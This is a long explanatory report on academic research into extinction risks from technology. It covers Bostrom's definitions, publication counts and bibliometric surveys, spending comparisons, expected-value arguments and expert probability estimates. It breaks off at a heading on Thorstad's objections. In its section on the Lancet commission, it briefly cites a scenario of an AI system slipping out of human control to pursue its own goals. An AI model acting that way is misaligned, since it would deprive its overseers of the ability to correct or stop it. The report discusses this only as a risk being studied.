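# Research on human extinction risks from technology: the case that it is underfunded, and how universities have responded

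## What extinction risks from technology are, and who studied them before 2012

Extinction risks from technology are ways that something people have made could wipe out the human species. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Physicists raised the possibility in the 1940s, while building the first atomic bomb. Half a century later, a handful of philosophers, scientists and lawyers began to treat human extinction as a research subject in its own right, and some of them complained that universities did almost no work on it. The complaint has since attracted donors, several research centres and a fair amount of criticism. Whether it is justified depends partly on what counts as an extinction risk, and writers on the subject use two overlapping terms.

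### Existential and global catastrophic risk

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Victims could recover from an endurable risk or find ways to cope, while a terminal risk would kill them or permanently cripple their prospects. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

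Because the definition includes lost potential, it covers more than extinction. Humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for instance under a world dictatorship that no revolt could remove. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also counted a permanent halt to technological progress, because he took humanity's potential to include a "posthuman" future in which people have outgrown their biological limits. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the field's beginnings to transhumanism, the movement that advocates outgrowing those limits. Someone who does not share that hope can still accept the part of the definition that concerns extinction.

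The other term, "global catastrophic risk", is looser. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an edited volume with chapters on hazards from asteroids to totalitarianism, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) apply it to any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They set no exact threshold. An event that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars falls short, one that kills 10 million or costs 10 trillion qualifies, and the cases in between are left vague. Seth Baum (2009), who reviewed the volume for the journal *Risk Analysis*, took the upper figures as the rough threshold. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, report later definitions that require the loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population. That would be about 800 million deaths today, eighty times the 10 million in the 2008 volume, so two authors who use the same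 term may mean very different events.

Existential risks are the most severe global catastrophic risks. The Spanish flu of 1918 killed tens of millions of people across the world and was a global catastrophe by the 2008 standard, but humanity recovered. Bostrom's example of an existential risk is a virus designed to combine long latency with high mortality. It could spread almost everywhere before anyone noticed and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Societies learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and reactor accidents by living through them, but Bostrom concludes that people have to learn about existential catastrophes beforehand, because there would be no second attempt. Much of the later case for research rests on this argument.

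### Why these authors look to technology

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural diseases have threatened humanity for as long as it has existed. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival so far to estimate how high the risk from natural causes could be. If these causes bring a constant yearly chance of extinction, μ, the probability that the species survives for *t* years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, and any higher rate would make it lower still, so they treat 1 in 14,000 as a ceiling. A less cautious standard, which rules out any rate that gives survival less than a one in ten chance, lowers the ceiling to 1 in 87,000. Under the same standard, counting from the emergence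 of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers it to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three ceilings are roughly 0.7, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent.

Bostrom had raised an obvious objection to this in 2002. Nobody lives on a planet where intelligent life died out, so any observer will find a history of survival, however dangerous the universe is. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors answer with a thought experiment. Suppose extinction typically strikes within 1,000 years, and a species typically needs a million years to produce scientists. The few species that succeed will be those that happened to do so very early, so their scientists would look back on about 1,000 years of history. Human scientists look back on 200,000 years, which suggests that the risk is not that high. In the simplest model of this kind, allowing for the bias raises the ceiling by less than a factor of two.

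The reply fails if science takes a long, fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years, that no species can shorten. We could then learn nothing about the danger from having survived that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible because chance plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change. This is a judgement, but a reasonable one, and the extinction rates of other mammals and other human species are consistent with their result.

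The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. With *t* set to 80 and the same one-in-ten standard, the formula rules out only yearly extinction risks above about 3 per cent. The record does not rule out any level of risk from a technology that nobody has built yet.

A short record offers no reassurance, but it isn't evidence of danger either. Bostrom had to look for that evidence in each technology. In one of his examples, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice altered the mousepox virus and accidentally produced a strain with 100 per cent mortality. By his account, it also killed half of the vaccinated animals. The method soon appeared in the open scientific literature. Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (tiny self-copying machines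 that could consume the biosphere) and nuclear war as the most likely causes of sudden extinction, with badly programmed superintelligence and engineered pathogens slightly lower and asteroids near the bottom. He offered this ranking as a basis for discussion.

He also thought it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, though he called this his subjective opinion. That figure is much less well supported than the ceiling on natural risk. But technology could be the main source of danger even if the probability were much lower than 25 per cent. If natural extinction has well under a 1 per cent chance per century, a human-made risk of 1 per cent over the same period would exceed it.

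Natural risk and anthropogenic risk (risk that arises from human activity) overlap. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that earthquakes kill mostly through buildings that people built, and that a disease that jumps from an animal to a human now travels by aeroplane. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, list Baum among the scholars who question whether "natural" global catastrophic risk is a sound category. Bostrom and Cirkovic still conclude that the most likely global catastrophes seem to arise from human activities. They also caution that infectious disease was already killing about 15 million people a year, and that it would be perverse if work on possible catastrophes drew attention away from actual ones.

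### From the atomic scientists to 2011

Before the first atomic test, in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, arguing that people can only make decisions based on what they know at the time. Soon after the war, physicists in Chicago started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to promote arms control. The well-known clock on its cover is set closer to midnight the more precarious the editors judge the world to be. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and mass movements later campaigned against nuclear weapons. Sundaram and Mani say these "concerned scientists" generally focused on one hazard at a time and wrote to alert politicians and the public. Academic study of how a catastrophe might unfold, or how probable it was, came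 second.

It was not clear that nuclear war could kill everybody. Studies that Bostrom and Cirkovic cite estimate that an all-out war between the United States and Russia would kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. Even the highest estimates total less than 5 per cent of the people then alive. In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated in the journal *Science* that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to chill land far from any explosion, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. Harvests could then fail in countries that had not been bombed. Researchers have disputed the severity of the effect ever since. In 2002 Bostrom still considered it poorly understood, and he included nuclear war in his list because nobody could be sure that anyone would survive it.

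The Canadian philosopher John Leslie brought the separate dangers together in *The End of the World* (1996), a book about human extinction. He is also known for the doomsday argument, which he developed from an idea of the physicist Brandon Carter. If humanity had an immensely long future, nearly all the humans who ever live would be born after us, and it would be odd to find ourselves so early. On this view, we should therefore raise our estimate of the chance that humanity will die out soon. Bostrom thinks some of the conditions the argument needs are not met in our case. Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at about 30 per cent.

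Martin Rees, a Cambridge astronomer, wrote *Our Final Century* (2003) for general readers and gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. He worried most about the power that new technology gives individuals. In his foreword to the 2008 volume, he compares this with the early days of steam, when a boiler explosion was horrible but the harm it could do was limited, whereas the harm a single fanatic with a biologist's skills could do might not be.

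These estimates are not directly comparable. Leslie's concerns the human species over five hundred years, Rees's concerns civilisation over one hundred, and Bostrom's covers every kind of existential disaster without a fixed date. All three are personal judgements by people who had thought about the matter longer than most.

Two later works moved the subject closer to policy analysis. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a leading figure in the economic study of law, applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, bioterrorism, physics experiments and climate change. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2007, the public health researcher Jason Matheny argued that efforts to lower the risk could be cost-effective.

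Most of these writers had jobs in other fields. Leslie taught philosophy, Rees was an astronomer, Posner was a judge, and Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when he wrote his 2002 paper. In it he remarked that scholars had done more work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks, and he later backed the comparison with a count. Oxford opened a centre for such questions in 2005. Baum reviewed the 2008 volume while in a geography department at Pennsylvania State University. He and the risk analyst Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small non-profit organisation outside any university, in 2011, a date that Sundaram and Mani also give.

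### How universities pay for research

Universities divide their academic staff among departments that mostly follow the established disciplines. Permanent staff hold established posts, which the university funds from its continuing budget or from an endowment (money it invests, spending only the yearly return). The continuing budget comes largely from student fees and public grants, so a department filling a post tends to look for someone who can teach its degree. A philosopher can study human extinction in such a post, as Leslie did, if he also teaches philosophy students. But there is no degree course in human extinction to justify hiring a second person, or a biologist for him to work with.

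Researchers who need more than their own time therefore apply for competitive grants. They send a proposal to a public agency or charitable foundation, where a panel of specialists ranks it against others. The winners receive money for a specific project, typically for three to five years. The grant also pays junior researchers, whose contracts end when it does. Applicants usually need to have a university job already. Many panels consist of experts from one discipline, who may struggle to judge a proposal that mixes ethics, virology and computer science.

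Gifts are the third source. A donor can endow a post permanently or give money for the university to spend down. Universities commonly spend around 4 per cent of an endowment each year. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, a gift of £5 million supports two people permanently or ten people for five years. A donor who believes a danger is close will probably prefer to have the money spent down.

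External funding consists of grants and spend-down gifts. A subject without a department depends on it almost entirely, because it has no student fees and no established posts to refill when they fall vacant. With external funding, a single enthusiastic donor can create a centre for a new subject within a year or two, and no philosophy or physics department has to give up a post. However, the staff must keep looking for their next contract, and the funder has a large say in which questions they study. The university still employs the staff and approves each appointment, so even a willing donor cannot keep a centre open without its consent.

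## Counting the papers: the 2012 comparison and the 2025 survey of the field

In August 2012, ten years after his remark about the dung fly, Bostrom searched Scopus, a commercial database of academic publications, and counted the papers for four phrases: "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" (a chemical compound) and "human extinction". He published the results in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) as a bar chart headed "Academic prioritisation". Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter critical of Bostrom, read the chart as showing 900 papers for dung beetles and fewer than 50 for human extinction. Bostrom found it "striking how little academic attention these issues have received" compared with less important topics.

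### What a phrase count measures

Counting a phrase works well for dung beetles but less well for human extinction. A biologist who studies dung beetles can hardly write an abstract without naming them. Human extinction could result from many different events, and the people who study those events seldom need the phrase. A virologist who develops a vaccine against an engineered disease, or a climate scientist who models the smoke from burning cities, may lower the risk of extinction without ever mentioning it. Even an author who has extinction in mind can write "the survival of humanity" or "the end of the world" instead.

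Bostrom acknowledges this in an endnote to the same passage, where he grants that much academic literature bears on individual existential risks. He says that scholarly work on existential risk as such, or on human extinction as such, is rare, and gives as examples Leslie's book, Matheny's article, his own 2002 paper and a 2009 book by Willard Wells. Someone who sees only the chart could conclude that hardly anybody works on the survival of the species, but the endnote supports only the narrower claim that few people study the threats to it together.

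Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in March 2020. They added two terms and a second database, JSTOR, which mainly holds publications in the humanities and social sciences.

| Search term | Scopus, 2012 | Scopus, 2020 | JSTOR, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dung beetle(s) | 900 | 2,103 | – |
| Human extinction | under 50 | 100 | 66,809 |
| Genocide | – | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | – | 138,280 | 134,089 |

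In Scopus, the ratio hardly changed. The counts for human extinction and dung beetles had both at least doubled, and there were still about twenty times as many papers on dung beetles. The beetle figure is a little suspicious, since it would mean that researchers had published more papers on dung beetles in under eight years than in all the years before. Scopus may have added older journals in the meantime, or one search may have covered only titles while the other also covered abstracts. Bostrom did not specify which parts of the record he searched, so nobody can repeat his count exactly.

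The JSTOR figure for human extinction, which would reverse the comparison, is almost certainly not a count of the phrase. It equals half of all the results for "extinction", and it is hard to believe that half of the authors who use that word mean human extinction. More likely, JSTOR returned every text that contained both words, including texts about animals that humans have wiped out. The word "extinction" alone is an even worse measure because, as Schuster and Woods point out, psychologists use it in a technical sense unrelated to species.

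Schuster and Woods mainly object that Bostrom's terms are too narrow. He classes genocide as a local risk, and therefore not an existential one. They reply that people who commit genocide try to permanently eliminate some ways of being human, so genocide concerns the whole species, and they criticise scholars of existential risk for ignoring the large literature on it. They may be right that these scholars should read it, but 7,166 papers on genocide are not evidence that many people study how all of humanity might die. They make a stronger point when they observe that searches for nuclear war, pandemics or engineered bioweapons also turn up huge amounts of research, though Bostrom had already conceded this in his endnote.

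### A wider search of the same database

A different search of Scopus finds much more on the subject. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020), in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, used 29 phrases, including "global catastrophe", "human survival" and "doom". They also looked for eight of the phrases in the papers' reference lists. They started with the search terms used for an earlier bibliography, then added terms to find the entries in it that their own search had missed.

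Such a search also brings in novels about the apocalypse and articles on insurance, so volunteers screened the abstracts through a website. They accepted a publication if it was explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of a catastrophe that would kill at least about 10 million people, end civilisation or cause human extinction. They would accept a paper on the chance that an asteroid could kill everyone, but not one on the geological traces of a past impact.

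By the end of August 2018, 51 people had screened 10,001 publications, and 2,313 of these had been judged relevant by at least one person. That is slightly more than the number of dung beetle papers found in the 2020 search. Shackelford and colleagues mention Bostrom's comparison and answer that the literature is "voluminous" and growing exponentially.

The figure of 2,313 is uncertain, however, because readers often disagreed about which publications were relevant. Two or more people judged 5,961 of the publications. At least one reader considered 1,722 of these relevant, but two or more did so for only 628. Votes on the 1,722 were split roughly evenly between accepting and rejecting. If the same proportions held for the whole collection, requiring two votes would leave about 840 publications, which is still at least seventeen times Bostrom's count from the same database.

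Agreement also varied by subject. It was highest for biotechnology and above average for artificial intelligence and climate change, but no better than average for ecosystem failure or for war and terrorism. Shackelford and colleagues warn that researchers may come to see the hardest-to-classify risks as marginal to their field. They also caution that their volunteers were not a random sample of people who work on these risks.

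The project continued as a public bibliography. To keep it up to date, the team trained a neural network on the readers' verdicts to pick out promising abstracts from each month's new publications. At its most cautious setting, the network found about 96 per cent of the relevant abstracts, but three in four of its suggestions were irrelevant, so people still make the final decision.

### Sorting 3,437 documents by their references

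Jehn and colleagues conducted the first systematic bibliometric study of the field (a study based on counts of publications, authors and citations), using the publications' reference lists to examine how they are connected. On 3 July 2024, they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue similar in scope to Scopus, for only two phrases, "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". The search covered titles, abstracts and, where OpenAlex had it, the full text, and returned 3,437 documents.

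The team then applied bibliographic coupling, a method that treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. A shared reference is better evidence of a common subject when few other documents cite it, so the method divides the weight of each shared reference by the number of times it occurs in the whole collection. Suppose two papers both cite Bostrom's 2002 article, which 200 documents in the collection cite, and a little-known study of seaweed farming, which four cite. The strength of the link between the papers is 1/200 + 1/4, or 0.255. A document's total link strength is the sum of its links to all the others.

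Next, a program called VOSviewer grouped the documents into clusters whose members had stronger links to one another than to the rest. The team discarded documents with no link, or only a very weak one, to the main body, along with any cluster of five or fewer documents. Much unrelated material remained, because authors also write about the "existential risk" to a single patient or to an industry. The researchers therefore read titles and abstracts, described each cluster independently and compared their descriptions. They dropped eight clusters that most of them thought irrelevant, and later three small ones with hardly any relevant documents. This left ten main clusters with 1,105 documents, about a third of what the search had returned.

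One of the two anonymous referees for Jehn and colleagues considered the method solid but pointed out that it depends on many subjective judgements, so another team would probably not get exactly the same clusters. The final set of 1,105 documents also doesn't show the size of the field. Roughly half of the original documents had dropped out because they shared too few references with the others, or because their reference lists in OpenAlex were wrong or missing. When the team went through this half by hand, they found many relevant works, including introductory books and much of the criticism of the field. Some of the 1,105 documents that remained were irrelevant.

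The clusters differ in how closely they deal with catastrophe, and a stricter definition of the field could exclude a good part of the total. "Foundations" contains the definitions, the methods for estimating risks and the debate about how much future generations should count. "Global resilience and food security" goes back to two papers from 2015 and covers questions such as how people could eat if smoke or volcanic ash blocked the sun. A small group of authors writes most of it. In the "Pandemics" cluster, most authors use "existential risk" loosely for any severe danger from disease. "Transhumanism" includes a long exchange over whether society should use biology to make people morally better, on the grounds that human psychology is poorly suited to modern dangers. The other six clusters are artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, risk management, reasoning about risk, and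 emerging biotechnologies. Authors in the biotechnology cluster seldom discuss global catastrophe directly.

About a quarter of the publications on catastrophic risk in a typical year focus on AI, with climate change close behind. This figure does not measure how much AI research concerns safety. The AI cluster includes work by authors who think the danger is exaggerated, and by others who discuss whether AI systems could have moral claims of their own. Jehn and colleagues attribute the emphasis on AI to the field's history. A referee objected to an earlier version of this explanation, noting that Bostrom's 2002 paper has one paragraph on AI and the 2008 volume has one chapter. In the published article, Jehn and colleagues accept that the 2002 paper mentions AI only in passing, but maintain that much of the early work gave it major attention.

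Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for about 60 per cent of the publications, and few authors live outside the richer countries. Critics of the field have also attacked this narrowness.

### How fast the literature has grown

Jehn and colleagues found about 10 documents for 2010 and more than 150 for 2023. This roughly fifteenfold increase over 13 years is equivalent to constant growth of about 23 per cent a year, with the number doubling roughly every three years and four months. Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz estimate in *Growth rates of modern science* (2021) that science as a whole grows by about 4 per cent a year over the long run. At that rate, 10 documents in 2010 would have become 17 by 2023.

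When a growth rate is calculated from a starting count of only 10 documents, a small error in that count changes the rate a lot. If the true number for 2010 had been 20, the yearly rate would fall to 17 per cent, still about four times the rate for all science. A more serious problem is that the phrases were new. Hardly anyone used "global catastrophic risk" before 2008. A volcanologist who first put it in an abstract in 2020 would have added to the count without changing her research.

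Jehn and colleagues reply that Shackelford's bibliography, in which people had judged each entry, shows the same overall trend. But in 2020, Shackelford and colleagues described a rapid rise in publications after 2000, then a rapid fall after 2010. Their bibliography has grown since, which may explain the difference, but the discrepancy makes the agreement less reassuring. The cluster of papers on food is better evidence that some of the growth is real. Researchers have spent a decade comparing the costs of emergency foods and modelling harvests under a darkened sky, and most of this work builds directly on the two papers from 2015.

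The number of documents dipped in 2020, although the number of scientific papers overall did not. Every cluster shrank or stayed flat that year except the one on pandemics. Jehn and colleagues suspect that people who normally studied other catastrophes had turned to COVID-19. If so, the field is small enough for one event to divert a noticeable share of its researchers.

The field also has no journal of its own. *Futures* comes closest, but the authors who publish there are mainly from the foundations cluster. Jehn and colleagues call the field "firmly established" but concede that it may still be too small to justify a separate journal.

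### What the two search terms leave out

Nuclear war has no cluster in the survey. Jehn and colleagues explain that researchers on nuclear war had formed their own field, with its own terms and references, long before anyone spoke of existential risk. A search for the two phrases therefore misses most papers that simulate the climate after a nuclear war or the failed harvests that would follow. By contrast, in a 2020 study that Jehn and colleagues cite, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found that 69 per cent of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library concerned nuclear war.

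Research on asteroids is missing too, and so is most research on ecological collapse. Jehn and colleagues suggest that the field has little interest in asteroids because a large impact is unlikely any time soon. They find the gap on ecological collapse more surprising and think it may have the same cause as the gap on nuclear war, namely an older community of researchers who see no need for the new vocabulary. They found nothing that examined war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk.

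Jehn's survey misses a 2024 study he led himself, on how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, because the study never uses either phrase. General discussions of catastrophe tend to name the concept, while researchers writing technical papers on a particular remedy have less reason to. The survey may make the field look more philosophical than it is.

The choice of search terms also affects who appears to belong to the field. *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* (Florian Jehn, 2023) counted authors in Shackelford's bibliography, which used a much wider range of search phrases. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, a specialist in emergency foods, came first and second, as they did in the 2025 survey. But the list of 25 also included the climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Toon, both known for work on nuclear winter, and two experts on asteroid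 impacts, while most of the ten leading authors in 2025 came from the food and foundations clusters.

Readers sharply criticised the 2023 list. One objected that such counts mainly reflect how people format and tag research. Another noticed that Jess Whittlestone, a British researcher on AI policy, was missing, and Jehn found only one of her papers in the bibliography. He defended the list as a rough guide to what people in the field consider part of the field, and changed the title, which had originally referred to the "top 25" researchers.

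Some of the literature never reaches an academic database. Researchers who work on the technical side of AI risk often publish on a website called the AI Alignment Forum. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found only a small fraction of this research in conventional academic outlets. Authors also post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. These posts vary in quality and mostly lack formal peer review. It makes sense to leave them out of a count of academic papers, but the count then understates how many people work on the problem.

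### Counting money instead

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, made a similar comparison of spending in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He wrote that humanity spends more on ice cream every year than on ensuring that its technologies do not destroy it. He used a market estimate of about $60 billion for ice cream in 2018. Nobody publishes a figure for spending to reduce existential risk, so he roughly estimated it himself, at on the order of $100 million a year.

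Ord's comparison depends on which spending counts as "aimed" at these risks. He cited an estimate of around 400 billion dollars a year for spending on climate change, several times the ice cream market. He did not count all of it, because much of the money went into power generation that countries would have had to build anyway, and because the threat to humanity's survival comes mostly from extreme warming. He treated the American government's 1.6 billion dollars of biosecurity spending similarly, since only a small part of it concerned the worst pandemics.

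These exclusions are defensible, but they narrow the count, as Bostrom's choice of phrase did. Ord counted work intended to reduce existential risk and left out most work that may reduce it as a side effect. Even if his figure were ten times too low, spending on ice cream would still be sixty times as high. If all climate spending counts, the comparison no longer holds. His estimate also dates from the late 2010s, before much of the growth in AI safety funding, and it covers practical measures as well as research, so it can't be used to show how little universities spend.

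He also compares the body that supports the international ban on biological weapons to an average McDonald's restaurant, which has a larger budget than the body's 1.4 million dollars a year. This is a fair criticism of how governments fund that body, but it is a small secretariat, and its budget was only a tiny part of what governments spend on biological threats.

### From a small literature to a neglected one

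By any of these counts, the literature whose main subject is human extinction or global catastrophe is small. At about 150 documents a year, a determined reader could get through all of it. Publication counts alone can't show that the subject is neglected, because they measure only the amount of work. A problem is neglected when it receives less work than its importance and the chance of progress justify.

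The size of a field can affect the value of further research. If the first researchers take up the easiest questions, a newcomer should find more left to discover in a small field than in a crowded one. But a field can also stay small because researchers have looked at it and seen no way to make progress, and Bostrom admits that the largest existential risks do not suit standard scientific methods. The count would be low in either case, so anyone who thinks 150 documents a year is too few has to explain what another could achieve and how much that would matter.

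## The argument from what is at stake

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. The 1 per cent who survive the first war can rebuild, and their descendants may live on Earth for another billion years. A war that kills everyone also prevents all of those later lives.

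### Bostrom's sum

Bostrom put numbers on this comparison in 2013, in the paper with the dung beetle chart. He assumes that a good life in the distant future counts for as much as one lived today, and that it is a loss if that life never begins. He estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any one time, there will be 10^16 (ten million billion) lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom considers this conservative because it leaves out the settlement of space and minds that run on computers. Including computer minds raises his figure to 10^52.

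He also assumes that people today can lower the probability of an existential catastrophe, at least slightly, and that the right measure of doing so is its expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes). A cut of one millionth of one percentage point is a cut of 10^−8, or one in a hundred million. The sum is then

10^16 lives × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives.

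So even this tiny cut in risk would be worth 100 million lives. The figure would remain large even if the inputs were badly wrong. If the population estimate were a thousand times too high, for example, the cut would still be worth 100,000 lives. Bostrom concludes that people who want to do good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok".

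### From lowering the risk to studying it

Someone who accepts this calculation could spend the money on vaccine factories, weapons inspectors or emergency food rather than university research. Bostrom's case for research rests on his earlier point that humanity would get no second attempt, and on his claim that the risks of extinction are still poorly understood, so donors often don't know what to fund.

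The risk analyst Tony Barrett (2017) uses decision analysis to ask how much money should go to measures that reduce the risk directly, and how much to research that helps people choose among those measures. The standard tool for such questions is the expected value of information, the amount by which knowing something would improve the expected result of a decision.

Suppose a donor has $1 billion to spend on one of two measures against engineered pandemics. One works in proportion to the money spent, the other is useless, and nobody knows which is which. If she picks at random, she can expect half the benefit of the measure that works. A study that reliably identified it would double her expected benefit, so she should be willing to spend up to half her budget on the study. If the study only raised her chance of picking correctly from 50 to 60 per cent, it would be worth at most a sixth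 of the budget, and if it couldn't change her choice, it would be worth nothing.

This makes research a good use of money when someone is ready to make a decision but doesn't know enough to make it. The argument is weaker when people already know of a promising measure but politics prevents it. For example, campaigners have asked the United States for decades to take its nuclear missiles off high alert, and another study may not help.

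### Counting only people alive now

Many people who do not think it is a loss if future people never exist may still want to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone alive. Posner's 2004 cost-benefit analysis was an early attempt to justify spending on prevention in terms that governments already use. Matheny's *Reducing the risk of human extinction* (2007) mainly counts future lives, and by that count a defence against large asteroids would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved, according to a summary by the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit organisation that Matheny advised. But he also considered what would be justified if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway. As quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), he found that the usual valuations of a life would still justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion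 a year on asteroid defence. The United States was then spending about $4 million a year looking for asteroids.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024) gives a more detailed version of the argument. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on these risks, and Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one of them occurring is about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years,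 roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme for the American government that includes vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and assume that it would cut the probability of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and the calculation excludes lives saved abroad.

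On these cautious assumptions, the programme's benefits would exceed its costs only if it removed more than about 0.06 percentage points of risk. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a higher value per life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. However, only part of the money would fund research. Their budget allows up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, but most of the spending would go to pandemic preparedness and monitoring.

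A simpler example shows how much depends on the size of the cut. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Both numbers are invented. With 8.2 billion people alive, the programme would save 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,200 each. If the same money removed less risk, the cost per life would rise:

| Cut in probability (percentage points) | Living people saved, in expectation | Cost per living person saved | Cost per life if 10^16 future lives count |
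|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 820,000 | $1,220 | $0.001 |
| 0.001 | 82,000 | $12,200 | $0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 8,200 | $122,000 | $0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 82 | $12.2 million | $10 |

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could prevent a death from malaria. The programme would save a life for less than that if it reduced risk by 0.01 percentage points, but not if it reduced risk by only 0.001. Governments of rich countries pay far more than charities do to save a life. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of preventing a death is $11.8 million. A government that valued the life of everyone in the world at that amount would roughly break even if the programme reduced risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point.

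If future lives count, every version of the programme is extremely cheap. Shulman and Thornley see this as a reason not to use future lives when arguing for public money. A government that took the figure of 10^16 seriously would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, for instance by keeping people in sealed underground colonies so that they could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. They expect voters would reject such a government. They also criticise Matheny for counting future lives and then applying the cost thresholds that governments use for ordinary health spending.

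### How likely the catastrophes are

The argument also needs an estimate of the danger, because no programme can remove more risk than there is. Ord puts existential risk over the next century at one in six. At a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 19 per cent chance of human extinction before 2100, but people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Shulman and Thornley cite this survey but warn that researchers' answers to an earlier one had varied implausibly with small changes in wording.

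Specialists and good forecasters disagree sharply about the risk of extinction from AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, held a tournament for experts on the various risks and for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over the next few months or years. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. An article in the Australian trade magazine IDM reports the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent" and omits the superforecasters' estimate. Neither group has a record of forecasting events decades away, and both gave their answers before the release of ChatGPT.

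Estimates are higher for smaller and nearer disasters. IDM also describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or large-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so the study was not a forecast of extinction.

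In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented findings at the World Health Summit in Berlin that covered extinction risks alongside ordinary diseases. The commission lists 17 threats and considers two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, capable of causing extinction this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a *Lancet* editorial that calls the likelihood of both "low". It also quotes the commission's list of ways malicious use could end in disaster, which includes losing control of an AI system that pursues its own goals.

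The commission estimates that malicious AI could lead to the loss of 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, about as many as obesity. This is presumably an average weighted by probability, since extinction in 2060 would take away around 400 billion years of life by then. According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the forecasters who advised the commission disagreed widely about AI. The estimate for AI is theoretical and rests on less data than the one for obesity. The count also stops at 2100, so it leaves out nearly all the lives in Bostrom's sum.

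The disagreement about probabilities may matter less to a donor than how much of the risk their money can remove. If $1 billion could remove one hundredth of the extinction risk from AI, saving a life would cost about $400 on the AI experts' estimate and about $3,200 on the superforecasters', counting only people now alive. Both figures are below GiveWell's $5,000.

### Thorstad's objections

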